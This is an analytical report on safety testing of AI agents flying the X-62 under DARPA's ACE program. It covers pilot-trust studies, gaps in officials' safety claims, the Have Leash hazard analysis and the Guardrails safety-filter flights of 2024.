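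ACE aimed to build trust in AI agents, but the people running it used the word in two ways. Valpiani defined trust as compliance, so he would trust an agent that achieved the objectives of a dogfight while keeping to the well-established safety and ethical norms that pilots are taught. A University of Iowa team instead treated trust as a pilot's state of mind and measured it by observing how pilots behaved while an agent flew.

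The university's Operator Performance Laboratory fitted two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors that record a pilot's physical responses. The researchers envisioned a future cockpit in which the agent would do the dogfighting while the pilot managed the wider battle. For *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues flew nine evaluation pilots through nine combat scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission-management task while monitoring the agent that controlled the aircraft. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their attention between checking it and other work, and their mental workload. They compared these measures with the pilots' own ratings of trust.

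These measures improve on a questionnaire because they can change from second to second during a fight. But they show how much a pilot trusts an agent without showing whether he should. An eye tracker could record the same behavior from a pilot who rarely checks a good agent and one who rarely checks a bad one. Highland and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to sort trust into appropriate, excessive and insufficient. Nine pilots are also too few to show how a squadron would behave.

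DARPA followed with a trust exercise in simulators in late January 2023 and planned trust flights in the X-62 for later that year. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the L-29s also went to Edwards for thirty days and supported Have Fortitude, a Test Pilot School project on trust in autonomy.

A later study, Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), which ACE partly funded, tested an aid that guides how pilots divide their attention during live combat manoeuvres. With the aid, pilots did better at their other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. But the agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated. Although the result is useful for cockpit design, it provides little evidence of how pilots would respond to an agent that made real mistakes while flying.

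ACE wanted pilots to trust an agent enough to look away and do other work, but the X-62's safety depends on a pilot who watches the agent all the time. As the agents improve and the safety pilot sees fewer problems, he may find it harder to keep watching closely. None of the trust studies measured this effect in the X-62's safety pilots.

### Secretary Kendall's flight

On 2 May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62 while an agent fought a crewed F-16. The Associated Press and NBC watched on condition that they report nothing until the flight was over. Copp reports that the X-62 flew at more than 550 miles an hour and pulled 5 g during an hour in the air. The agents had made about two dozen similar flights since September 2023.

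Copp writes that the two aircraft came "within 1,000 feet of each other", which is closer than the closest pass announced for September 2023. Shield AI gives 1,000 feet as the minimum distance, so if Copp's figure is exact and the rule applied that day, the aircraft flew closer than allowed. It's more likely that she was given a round number or that the crews were working to a different limit. She does not report a broken rule or an interrupted fight. Nobody outside the program can tell which explanation is right without the recorded distance.

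After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he added that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. The flight was weak evidence for that confidence. The team had prepared for it with a series of tests since April, so the hour-long flight mainly showed that the team could repeat what it had already done. The agent's weapons were also simulated, and a dogfight against a known opponent doesn't test all the abilities needed to choose when to fire at a real target. At best, the flight showed that a senior official was willing to accept the same risk as the crew.

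### What the safety claims cover

Officials made several claims about how safely the agents flew, each narrower than it may sound and not all about the same flights.

| Claim | Reported by | Flights covered | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots did not have to use the safety switch | Edwards Air Force Base | The dogfights over Edwards | Automatic trips, and all earlier flights |
| Pilots never had to take control away from the AI | Air & Space Forces Magazine, from Hefron | The flights before the dogfights | Whether this includes takeovers after a trip |
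| The pilots never had to take over | Aerospace America | The September 2023 dogfights | The same |
| No violations of the training rules | The War Zone, from DARPA's video | "This test campaign" | Which flights that means, and who counted |

The first claim leaves out automatic trips, which need no switch. Hefron's is stronger, because after a trip the safety pilot has to fly the aircraft, which most people would call taking control. Read strictly, though, Hefron's claim could still be true if trips occurred, because a trip takes control from the agent before the pilot acts. Air & Space Forces Magazine and Aerospace America both paraphrase the officials, so the exact wording can't settle the question.

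In The Air Current, Gray described a trip but did not say that a learned agent had ever caused one, so it remains unknown whether any did between 2022 and 2024. Even if none did, the reason could be that the agents flew well inside the limits or that the test plans kept them away from conditions in which they would have failed.

The claim that no training rules were violated has a similar gap. An unidentified speaker in DARPA's video said the X-62's safety features let the team take "elevated technical risks", and added that there were no violations "in this test campaign". That phrase could mean the September dogfights or all 21 flights. Breaking Defense took the video to mean that the X-62 never violated the norms, without the qualification. No public account reports a violation in the earlier flights. The closest is Shield AI's story of agents that closed in too fast, which an agent can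 do without breaking a numerical limit.

The number of violations also depends on when pilots step in. If a pilot calls off a fight at 1,500 feet because the agent is heading for 500, no violation of the 1,000-foot rule is counted. The safety system has worked, but the agent has not complied on its own. The number of fights that crews called off early, and the reasons, would test the agents' training much better than the number of violations.

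### Who won, and what else officials withheld

Hefron and Valpiani declined to say who won the dogfights, citing national security. Hefron also argued that the question misses the point, because the team had many test objectives and mainly wanted to show that it could test agents safely in air combat. That is reasonable for a safety test, but also convenient for a program that didn't want to publish a score.

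There are some hints about how well the agents performed. Copp reports that some AI versions tested on the X-62 were already beating human pilots, but does not say how often or whether this was in real flight. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that his company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements. He did not say against whom, and his company sells the agent. Valpiani said only that the agents "performed well in general".

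A published score would still be hard to interpret. The agents received their opponent's state directly, which would have favoured them because they could not lose sight of the other aircraft or misjudge its distance, as a human pilot can. But if the X-62's 2001 limits still applied, its agents could pull only 6.8 g, and officials have not said whether the crewed F-16s kept to the same limit. The starting positions would also have affected the result. A fair comparison would need the conditions of each fight and the number of fights, which officials have not given.

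Valpiani also said that the agents sometimes behaved differently from what the testers expected of human pilots, but he gave no examples. Examples would probably be more useful than the score to a pilot flying beside one of these agents, who can plan around an aircraft that fights badly in a familiar way but not around one that unexpectedly turns toward him.

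## Have Leash: a hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues published a hazard analysis for Have Leash, a hypothetical X-62 flight test that would have added protection against midair collisions, which the aircraft's safety trips do not provide. A neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, and a safety filter between the network and the flight controls would correct any command that led toward a collision or out of the test airspace. The team did the analysis before designing the system, so the analysis produced requirements and no flight results.

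In a rejoin, the wingman starts well away from the lead aircraft, closes in, and holds a set distance and angle behind it for a minimum time. The wingman would have been either the X-62 or an LJ-25 Learjet that Calspan operates as a flying simulator, with a safety pilot and an engineer aboard. The lead pilot only had to fly a planned manoeuvre predictably, which left the wingman responsible for avoiding a collision.

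The plan increased the risk gradually. The wingman could first join up on a lead aircraft that existed only in a computer, or on one flown by a pilot in a ground simulator, with its position sent up to the real wingman. The crew would test the filter with a scripted controller before relying on it with the network. A script can steer toward the lead aircraft on schedule, while a well-trained network might never do anything the filter needed to correct. The last two tests would have compared a network trained without the filter to one trained with it. A network trained with a filter never experiences the collisions the filter prevents, so it might learn to depend on the filter.

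### The method in six steps

Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA starts from the commands that people and machines give one another, whereas many older methods start from a broken part and trace what follows. Analysts can therefore also use STPA to find accidents in which every part works as designed.

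1. List the losses that nobody will accept. For Have Leash these were death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed mission.
2. List the hazards, which are conditions that can lead to a loss. There were six: flying too close to another aircraft or the ground, losing control, leaving the allowed airspace, manoeuvring hard enough to hurt the pilot or the airframe, losing the test data, and failing to carry out the planned test. Turn each hazard into a rule that the system must obey.
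3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back.
4. Take each signal in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe to send it, to withhold it, to send it too early or too late, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time. Each answer is an unsafe control action.
5. Write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about.
6. Write a requirement that would prevent each scenario or limit the damage.

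The analysis lists manoeuvring too hard as a hazard because of the "do no harm" criterion for Auto-GCAS. It also lists lost data, because a crew that loses its data has to fly the test again and face the same risks.

The Air Force had some experience with STPA. Montes applied it to a product test in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (2016), compared the result with the service's usual safety planning, and surveyed test professionals on its usefulness. Hobbs and colleagues identify that test as Have Raider, the 2015 formation test on VISTA. Montes argued that testing parts one at a time misses hazards that arise only when the parts work together.

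STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so a safety review board that has to rate a test as low, medium or high risk must get that estimate elsewhere.

### Three layers around the network

The plan put three protections around the network, each with its own job.

| Layer | What it checks | How it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Distance from the lead aircraft, and the airspace boundary | Replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one |
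| Safety trips | The aircraft's own angles, speed, loads and control movements | Disconnect the network and the filter, and give the aircraft to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | Anything he can see, including hazards outside the automatic limits | Takes control |

The control selector determines which commands reach the aircraft. It normally passes on the filter's output, but switches to the safety pilot's commands when a trip limit is broken or the pilot asks for control.

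The team also wrote four "soft" constraints, which the network should learn to respect but no automatic system enforces. Within 500 feet of the lead aircraft, for example, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. Between 300 and 100 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet a second. It should stay 50 feet away from the path the lead aircraft flew during the past minute, where the jet wash could upset it. Passing through jet wash quickly may be harmless, so a hard limit would interrupt the test more often than safety requires. The safety pilot would decide when a breach had lasted too long.

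### When the filter causes the hazard

In one of the analysis's unsafe control actions, the filter itself sends a command that brings the wingman too close to the lead aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues list nine ways this could happen. For instance, the filter might receive a wrong position report, or an operator might enter the wrong minimum distance.

Another is a mismatch of units, with the filter sending a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots. Suppose both aircraft are flying at 600 feet per second, about 355 knots, with the wingman 500 feet behind. To hold that speed, the filter sends 600, and the wingman accelerates toward 600 knots. If its speed increases by 10 feet per second each second, it closes the gap in ten seconds. It is then flying at about 415 knots, still below the 440-knot limit that applied to VISTA in 2001, so the trips would not have acted.

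The filter's attempts to slow the aircraft would not help at first either, because a command to slow to 500 feet per second would reach the aircraft as 500 knots. The filter could still turn the aircraft away, since the unit mismatch affects only speed. If it did not, the safety pilot would have to prevent the collision.

The filter's output must therefore use the units and format the selector expects. Ground testing would probably catch a mismatch. Faults in the filter's computation are harder to find, so the analysis requires two independent computations, a check that the answer is reasonable, a safety pilot ready to take over, or some combination. That wording would let a test team rely on the pilot alone. This may be acceptable for a short crewed test, but an uncrewed aircraft would need one of the other safeguards.

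A filter can also cause a hazard when it works as designed. It has no information about jet wash, so it might avoid a collision by steering into the disturbed air behind the lead aircraft, where the wingman could lose control. Hobbs and colleagues leave jet wash to the safety pilot rather than the filter.

### When one layer switches off another

The trips disconnect the whole experimental system, including the filter. If the filter commanded a 7 g turn to avoid the lead aircraft and the trips still acted at 6.8 g, the aircraft would lose its collision protection in the middle of the turn. It would then steady itself, as it does after any trip, when it needed to keep turning, and the safety pilot would have to finish the manoeuvre. No part fails in this scenario, so an analysis that looked only for failed parts would miss it.

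Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to avoid collisions without exceeding the trip limits. Because this limits how hard the aircraft can turn, the filter has to act earlier. An aircraft turning at 5 g instead of 6.8 g takes about 17 per cent longer to move the same distance sideways. The analysis doesn't specify how much margin the filter should keep from the trip limits.

The filter also has to start from a safe position. If the crew switched it on with the wingman already too close to the lead aircraft and closing fast, there might be no safe command. The interface would check the distance from the lead aircraft and the airspace boundary before the crew could start a test run. It would also warn them before they turned the filter back on in a position that already broke a limit.

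### One wrong position for every layer

Several layers protect an aircraft better than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several protections a common-cause failure. (Hobbs and colleagues use "common cause scenarios" more loosely, for 14 general conditions that can lead to hazards, such as a GPS dropout or a distracted pilot.)

In the plan's control structure, the network, the filter, the trip monitor and the crew all receive the same position reports. In one unsafe control action, the aircraft supplies a wrong estimate of its state, and the network and the filter act on it. The wingman's information about the lead aircraft has the same weakness, because it depends on reports the lead sends by radio.

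The analysis mentions that one aircraft might take off with its clock set wrong. Suppose the lead aircraft's clock is half a second behind. The wingman would treat each report as half a second older than it is and, at 600 feet a second, project the lead's position 300 feet too far forward. If the crew had asked to fly 500 feet behind the lead, the network would settle 200 feet behind it. A filter set to keep the aircraft at least 250 feet apart would calculate a separation of 500 feet and leave the command unchanged. The trips would not act, because the wingman's own speed, angles and loads would be normal.

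Several requirements address this. The crews must set the clocks correctly before takeoff and keep them synchronised, and both aircraft must check whether each report is reasonable. But a constant clock offset might pass that check, because each report would agree with the one before it.

The remaining defence is the safety pilot's view out of the window, which Hobbs and colleagues count as a separate source of truth. An experienced pilot should easily notice if an aircraft shown 500 feet away on the display is actually 200 feet away. This helps explain why the plan allowed flights only in daylight and clear weather.

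But the pilot has to be able to see the lead aircraft. Under one of the soft constraints, the wingman should stay at or below the lead's altitude when they are within 500 feet of each other, so that the wingman's nose does not block the view. The network learns to do this in training, but nothing forces it to. The pilot is therefore not fully independent of the network, and the plan requires him to stop the test if he loses sight of the lead for too long.

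Another weak point in the control structure is that the pilot's request to take over goes through the trip monitor, which signals the selector to switch. A failed monitor could miss both a limit violation and the pilot's request. The analysis requires the monitor to hand control to the pilot whenever it has a fault, but a monitor that stopped working without detecting the fault would not do so. The control structure diagram is part of a plan, and the real X-62 may give the pilot a more direct switch.

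Most of the proposed responses to a fault end with the safety pilot flying. The selector defaults to him if it has a fault or gets no signal from the filter. If he were unconscious, nearly all of these responses would fail. Under the plan, pilots are to check their health before the flight and end a test run early if they think they may be impaired. These precautions would not have helped the student over Arizona, who passed out without the usual warning.

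### What the requirements leave undecided

The filter must correct any command that would bring the aircraft too close to another or take it out of the airspace. Its corrections must stay within the limits of the airframe, the flight envelope and the pilot's body, and it must act only when necessary. If it can't find a safe command, it must alert the pilot and give up control.

The goal of acting "only when necessary" also led Auto-GCAS's designers to measure how late test pilots pull up. Hobbs and colleagues give no such measurement for a rejoin. They say designers should later set the filter's speed, its tolerance for noisy data, and acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. Under many other requirements, the crew must follow a contingency plan, and they acknowledge that these plans would be difficult to write and would create further requirements. They describe their tables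 as work in progress. The analysis is therefore better evidence about what could go wrong than about whether a finished design would be safe.

### The filter in simulation

Two of the Have Leash analysts, Hobbs and Dunlap, later helped design filters that could do the job. The resulting study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, compared three versions on a simplified aircraft model. The primary controller was an ordinary autopilot following a planned path.

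In the collision test, another aircraft started 10,000 feet to the right and closed at 400 feet a second, so the two would have met after 25 seconds. The filter had to keep their centres about 100 feet apart, which leaves roughly 50 feet between two F-16s flying nose to tail. The other test used a vertical wall as a geofence.

The simplest version avoided the other aircraft by speeding up and climbing. It could not command a roll, so it could not turn. At the geofence it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop before crossing, which satisfied the boundary rule but is impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft. The mathematical guarantee of safety applied only to a model that did not include stalling.

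A second version, which could also command a roll, had to deal with the other aircraft and a two-walled geofence at the same time. It climbed and turned left to avoid the other aircraft, then turned right to stay inside the geofence. It never returned full control because the planned path led through the wall, so its own aircraft flew along the boundary instead.

The third version adjusted only the autopilot's target speed and direction. It needed no detailed model of the aircraft and stayed safe in the same scenario, but with larger control movements.

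The researchers then tested the version of the filter that could roll the aircraft on a more realistic model of the X-62, built from flight-test data, with a neural network flying. The network had learned to hold a given altitude, heading and speed with the wings level, which is much easier than a rejoin or a dogfight. The aircraft was heading toward another one, and the filter steered it clear. This run did not include a geofence.

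The simulation would have stopped if the aircraft had exceeded limits on quantities such as angle of attack, load factor and control movement. It never stopped, but only because the researchers tuned the filter's settings to keep the aircraft within those limits. Their safety proof assumes that the aircraft can carry out whatever the filter commands, and they left a proof that respects the aircraft's limits to future work. The evidence for the X-62 is therefore one successful scenario with tuned settings. In that run, the filter met the Have Leash requirement to avoid collisions without tripping the aircraft's safety limits, but it has not been proven to do so in general.

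Tuning also affects how often a filter intervenes. The published settings imply that the simplest version would start correcting commands about 20 seconds before the aircraft broke the minimum distance, whereas Auto-GCAS acts only when less than a second is left. A filter can act earlier because its corrections are gentler. But if a wingman were closing at 50 feet a second, the corrections would start 1,000 feet before the minimum distance, in the middle of a normal rejoin. Engineers could set the filter to act later, but its manoeuvres would then be harder and come closer to the trip limits.

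### Have Raider, and whether Have Leash ever flew

VISTA had already flown an automatic rejoin in the 2015 Have Raider test. Smithsonian magazine's *Military Drones Can Now Deal With Threats on Their Own* reports that VISTA detected a lead aircraft, joined it and flew in formation. The controller used conventional control theory, so engineers could analyse it with methods not available for a neural network.

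The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System aboard, a relative of Auto-GCAS, recorded when it would have acted but did not take control. This kind of test shows how often a safety system would interrupt a mission, at no risk to the crew. That is useful in formation flying, where aircraft come close on purpose and false alarms are a particular concern. But it can't show that the avoidance manoeuvre works, because the system never flies one. Hobbs and colleagues do not report how many times the system would have acted.

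The follow-up, Have Raider II, tested mission planning. Lockheed Martin (2017) announced it in April 2017 as a joint demonstration with the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Test Pilot School and Calspan. VISTA flew a simulated ground attack and changed its route when missile sites appeared, even after the testers cut its data link. According to Smithsonian magazine, VISTA flew alone and took commands over the data link from a lead aircraft on the ground, so the flights could not have tested collision avoidance between the two aircraft.

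There appears to be no public report that Have Leash ever flew. Learned agents flew the X-62 from December 2022, but in air combat rather than formation flying, and public accounts of those flights do not mention a collision filter of this kind. The most similar flight test took place in September 2024, when the X-62 tested the filter described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Human pilots took the network's place and deliberately pushed against the filter's limits. By the end of 2024, the X-62 had publicly flown learned agents and a safety filter, but not a learned agent with a filter that keeps it from hitting another aircraft.

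## Guardrails: a filter that corrects commands

A safety trip on the X-62 ends the manoeuvre, and the crew have to set up the test again before they can collect more data. This causes little delay if a learned agent rarely goes near a limit. But in air combat the best turn is often the hardest one the aircraft can fly, so a good agent spends much of its time close to the limits that trigger a trip.

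*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes Guardrails, a filter built for that situation. Its developers are Aaron Ames of Caltech, Max Cohen of North Carolina State University, Tamas Molnar of Wichita State University and Andrew Singletary, chief executive of the robotics-safety company 3Laws. The filter receives the pilot's commands before the flight controls do. It passes them on almost unchanged when the aircraft is far from any limit. As the aircraft gets closer to a limit, the filter mixes them with commands from a safe manoeuvre, so the aircraft can keep flying along the edge of its permitted airspace while the test continues.

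### Finding the safe states

The engineers write each limit as a safety function *h*, whose value is positive while the aircraft respects the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, *h* is the aircraft's altitude minus the floor's. For a geofence, they start with the distance to the boundary and convert it into a measure of time to collision, because a fast aircraft heading straight at the boundary has less time to avoid it than a slow one at the same distance. When several limits apply, they use the smallest value of *h*.

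As with the car near the wall, a positive *h* is not enough to make the aircraft safe. The filter also needs a backup manoeuvre, and the team chose a level 180-degree turn. Turning around takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and holding altitude keeps it between the floor and the ceiling. The filter turns the aircraft left or right, whichever is shorter.

From the aircraft's current state, the filter simulates the whole backup turn and records the lowest value that *h* reaches on the way. It also checks, with a second function *h*<sub>b</sub>, that the aircraft finishes the turn within a set time *T*. The smaller of the two results is

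*h*<sub>I</sub> = min( lowest *h* during the simulated turn, *h*<sub>b</sub> at time *T* ).

If *h*<sub>I</sub> is zero or more, the aircraft could start the turn now without breaking any limit. The states that meet this condition make up the safe set. Nobody has to map that set before the flight, because the filter only has to calculate whether the aircraft is inside it at that moment, and how far inside.

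The geometry of the turn shows how the safe set differs from the permitted airspace. A level turn at speed *V* and bank angle φ has a radius of

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ).

At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn radius *R* is about 2,350 metres. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence must begin its turn at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling. If its path meets the boundary at an angle α, it needs only *R*(1 − cos α) to turn, which is about 315 metres at 30 degrees. An aircraft flying parallel to the boundary can in principle fly right beside it.

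### Mixing the pilot's command with the backup

The filter then combines two commands, the pilot's and the one the backup turn would use at that moment:

*u* = (1 − λ)·*u*<sub>pilot</sub> + λ·*u*<sub>backup</sub>, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, *h*<sub>I</sub>)).

The weight λ is the backup's share of control. It equals 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup flies alone, and shrinks toward zero further inside. The constant β sets how quickly it shrinks.

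As an example with invented numbers, let β = 2 and *h*<sub>I</sub> = 0.5, so that λ = e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees a second toward the boundary, and the backup turn requires 20 degrees a second the other way, written as −20. The filter sends 0.63 × 40 + 0.37 × (−20), or about 18 degrees a second. The aircraft still rolls toward the boundary, but at less than half the rate the pilot commanded.

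As *h*<sub>I</sub> falls, the backup's share of the command grows. At *h*<sub>I</sub> ≈ 0.2 the two commands cancel and the aircraft stops rolling. If a pilot demanded 80 degrees a second instead of 40, they would cancel at about 0.11. Pushing harder would bring him closer to the edge, but he couldn't cross it, because his command has no effect when *h*<sub>I</sub> is zero.

The exponential never reaches zero on the safe side, so the filter always changes the command a little. At *h*<sub>I</sub> = 2 it would reduce the pilot's command of 40 degrees a second by about one degree a second, which he might not notice. The developers' claim that Guardrails does not affect handling away from the limits is therefore true in practice but not exactly.

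The safety proof is short. Before the aircraft can leave the safe set, it has to reach the edge. At the edge only the backup is in control, and by construction the backup turn started from there stays inside the limits. The proof assumes little about the pilot except that his commands don't jump as the aircraft's state changes. They may jump over time for other reasons, such as a change of mind. A neural network built from the usual layers meets that condition. An agent that chooses among several policies, like one of the AlphaDogfight entries, might not, because its command can jump when it switches policies.

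### What blending saves, and what it gives up

Most filters of this family instead search for the permitted command closest to the pilot's, which requires knowing how *h*<sub>I</sub> would change with every small change in the aircraft's state. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) measure the computation needed for an aircraft model with the same eight state variables as Guardrails. At each step, the search has to solve 72 differential equations and then an optimisation problem with many constraints. Blending needs only the eight equations of the simulated turn.

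Singletary, Swann and colleagues had already flown the same blend on a drone in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), using a 10-gram microcontroller that took about a third of a millisecond for each calculation. In one test, a pilot flew the drone toward an invisible barrier at 104 kilometres an hour and kept commanding it forward. The drone began to brake 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short. In another, the drone fell from 70 metres with no commands from the pilot and stopped 1.8 metres above the ground. The backup manoeuvre is simple for a drone because it can stop and hover, whereas an F-16 has to keep moving and needs miles of airspace for its backup.

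Blending also addresses a problem with the team's earlier filter for fixed-wing aircraft. The proof for that filter assumed that the aircraft could carry out any command, and *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* had suggested a backup manoeuvre as a possible remedy. If the pilot's roll rate and the backup's are both within the aircraft's limits, any blend of the two is too.

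The drawback is that λ depends on the aircraft's position and motion, not on the pilot's command. Suppose an aircraft is close to its floor with λ at 0.9, and the pilot pulls 3 g to climb away while the backup commands 1 g. The filter sends 1.2 g. A filter that chose the closest safe command would allow the full pull, because climbing is safe. The simpler switching filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe in their tutorial would also allow it. That filter simulates the backup from the state that the pilot's command would lead to, and overrides the pilot only if the backup fails in that simulation. With the blend, the pilot regains authority only as the aircraft moves away from the limit.

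Singletary and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the drone version, which is slow to move along a boundary. They also had to make the drone's backup push away from the barrier, because a backup that only stopped there would have left the pilot stuck with no control.

### The flights of September 2024

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the team and the Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62 at Edwards, completing 14 test points in five flights with a human pilot giving the commands. As far as the developers know, this was the first time anyone had flown a controller based on this branch of control theory on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

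Guardrails connected to the aircraft through SACS, the same system that hosts the learned agents. SACS supplied the aircraft's state, converted the filter's load-factor commands into pitch-rate commands for the layers below, and passed roll-rate commands on without conversion. The team tuned the backup turn in simulation and adjusted it after pilots described how it felt.

The filter enforced the load-factor limit by clamping rather than blending. It raised any request below 0.2 g to 0.2 g and lowered any request above 4 g to 4 g. In the team's model, the aircraft's load factor approaches the commanded value smoothly and never passes it, so limiting the command should be enough to limit the load.

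The published account describes six test runs in detail. Pilots deliberately tried to break the limits in all of them.

| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limits, and the measured load briefly passed them |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bounced gently near the floor |
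| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll toward it | The aircraft banked away and flew parallel to it |
| Geofence and floor | Flew at the geofence with the nose about five degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up above the floor |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the geofence twice, then pulled hard at the floor | The aircraft banked to about 75 degrees, with the load command held to 4 g |

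The sixth run lasted ten minutes and used the same three kinds of limit as the last row. The pilot tried to exceed the limits several times, and each time the filter took control and then gave it back.

In the geofence run, the aircraft began banking away about 25 seconds into the recording and settled parallel to the boundary. From about 35 to 60 seconds, the pilot commanded hard rolls toward the boundary. The filter reduced these to small rolls, the aircraft held its course, and the test continued.

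The combined runs were harder for the filter because meeting each limit left less room to meet the others. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g cap. At that bank, the vertical part of 4 g of lift exceeds the aircraft's weight by only 3.5 per cent. With that margin, an aircraft descending at five degrees and 200 metres a second would take about 50 seconds to level off and lose around 1,400 feet. At 60 degrees of bank, it would need less than two seconds and about 50 feet. A filter that turned as tightly as the load limit allowed would therefore have almost no spare lift to keep the aircraft above the floor, and would have to stop the descent before the bank grew steep.

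### Overshoots, bouncing and early intervention

The developers report a 100 per cent success rate and write that Guardrails satisfied the prescribed limits in all the tests, but in their data the measured load factor passed its limits by fractions of a g in several runs. This happened because the real aircraft's response is more complicated than the smooth lag in the model. The overshoots posed little danger at 4 g, well below the 6.8 g that VISTA could reach under its 2001 limits. They would matter more if engineers set the cap just below a trip threshold, where a fraction of a g could cause the trip the filter was meant to prevent. The team suggests either leaving a margin or treating load factor as a state to control, with a better model of how the aircraft responds.

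A second problem appeared in the altitude run. For most of the time between about 250 and 300 seconds, the aircraft oscillated mildly up and down as the pilot pushed it toward the floor. Whenever it neared the floor, λ rose and the backup pushed it away. That lowered λ, and the pilot pushed it back. The aircraft stayed above the floor, but a similar oscillation could make precise flying near a limit difficult.

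The team also found that the filter began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, though the article doesn't give the distance. Unlike the research behind Auto-GCAS's timing, the published Guardrails tests didn't measure how late pilots would turn away on their own. Pilots were trying to break the limits in every published run, so the runs also provide little evidence of how often the filter would interfere with a pilot flying normally.

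Fourteen successes in 14 attempts are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of almost one in five. That calculation also assumes the test points were independent samples from the same conditions, but the team chose them and made them progressively harder. The flights show that the method works on a real fighter in the conditions the team tried, but not how rarely it would fail.

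### How much control to leave the pilot

The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup a larger share near the limits or by making the backup manoeuvre more forceful. It decided against both because it wanted the pilot to keep meaningful control near the limits. λ stayed below 1 throughout the altitude run, so the pilot always had some influence.

In the geofence run, by contrast, λ was close to 1 while the pilot rolled toward the boundary, so the backup did nearly all the flying and the pilot's remaining share was too small to matter. Letting the pilot keep partial authority was a stated aim of the altitude test, but Guardrails does not necessarily achieve it at every limit.

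In the team's formula, the constant β sets both how strongly the backup acts near the limit and how far from the limit it starts to interfere. Lowering β from 2 to 1 in the earlier example raises the backup's share at *h*<sub>I</sub> = 0.5 from 37 to 61 per cent, which should damp a pilot's push against the limit. But it also raises the share at *h*<sub>I</sub> = 2 from under 2 per cent to nearly 14, which would make the early activation worse. Raising β to 10 leaves the pilot with more than 99 per cent of the control at *h*<sub>I</sub> = 0.5, but the backup then has to take over in a much thinner strip next to the limit.

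Researchers disagree about whether blending or optimisation is more prone to oscillation. In a simulated pendulum, Singletary and colleagues found that the optimising filter oscillated when they tuned it to approach the boundary quickly, which they attributed to numerical instability in the optimisation. The blend stayed smooth. In 2025 van Wijk and colleagues reported the reverse for a simulated aircraft flying at a geofence. The blend's weight kept switching between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rocked from side to side, while the optimising filter flew smoothly. Both results are plausible because tuning affects both methods, but the X-62's bouncing is flight evidence that the blend can oscillate on a real aircraft.

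Van Wijk and colleagues propose a compromise. Their filter also mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, but it calculates the smallest backup share that satisfies the safety conditions instead of reading the share off a fixed curve. Because the calculation includes the pilot's command, a pull away from the floor could pass unchanged. The filter requires 24 differential equations, three times as many as the blend and a third as many as the full search. The oscillation disappeared in their simulations. Like the blend, the filter applies the same share to roll and pull, so a pilot fighting the geofence can also lose some control over altitude. They have not reported a flight test.

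*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues for switching rather than blending on systems with little computing power, because safety filters can chatter and blended controllers are hard to certify formally. The certification objection has some force despite the Guardrails proof. With a switch, an assessor can examine the backup on its own, since it flies the aircraft alone whenever it is in control. With a blend, the aircraft spends much of an intervention on a path that neither the pilot nor the backup would have flown, and part of every command still comes from the unverified component. The proof covers the blend, but only if the aircraft behaves like the model.

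### The simplified aircraft behind the guarantee

The model treats the F-16 as a point with no angle of attack or sideslip, moved only by gravity and lift. It ignores wind, and it leaves out changes in airspeed because Guardrails does not control the throttle. A simple model helps keep the calculation fast enough to repeat in flight, and engineers commonly design flight controls on simplified models. The developers also cite research in which filters based on far cruder models kept drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots safe. Such safety arguments generally depend on the lower-level controls following the filter's commands closely. The load-factor overshoots show that the X-62's controls followed them well, but not perfectly.

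Airspeed may be the more serious omission. The team reports rapid losses of speed in some tests and suggests limits on angle of attack and pitch to prevent them. Hard turns are one way to lose speed, because the drag caused by producing lift grows with the square of the load factor. At a given speed, it is about 15 times higher in a 3.9 g turn than in level flight. The lowest speed at which the wing can hold the aircraft up also nearly doubles. If the aircraft slowed too far in the backup turn, it could not pull the load assumed in the simulated turn, and the filter's estimate of the available room would be wrong.

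Wind could cause a similar error. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, an aircraft heading straight at a geofence needs about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it. A 50-knot wind blowing toward the boundary would carry it almost 500 metres in that time. The filter's position updates would include the drift, but the safe set would still be smaller than the filter had calculated. A larger margin would cover this, but the filter would then intervene even earlier.

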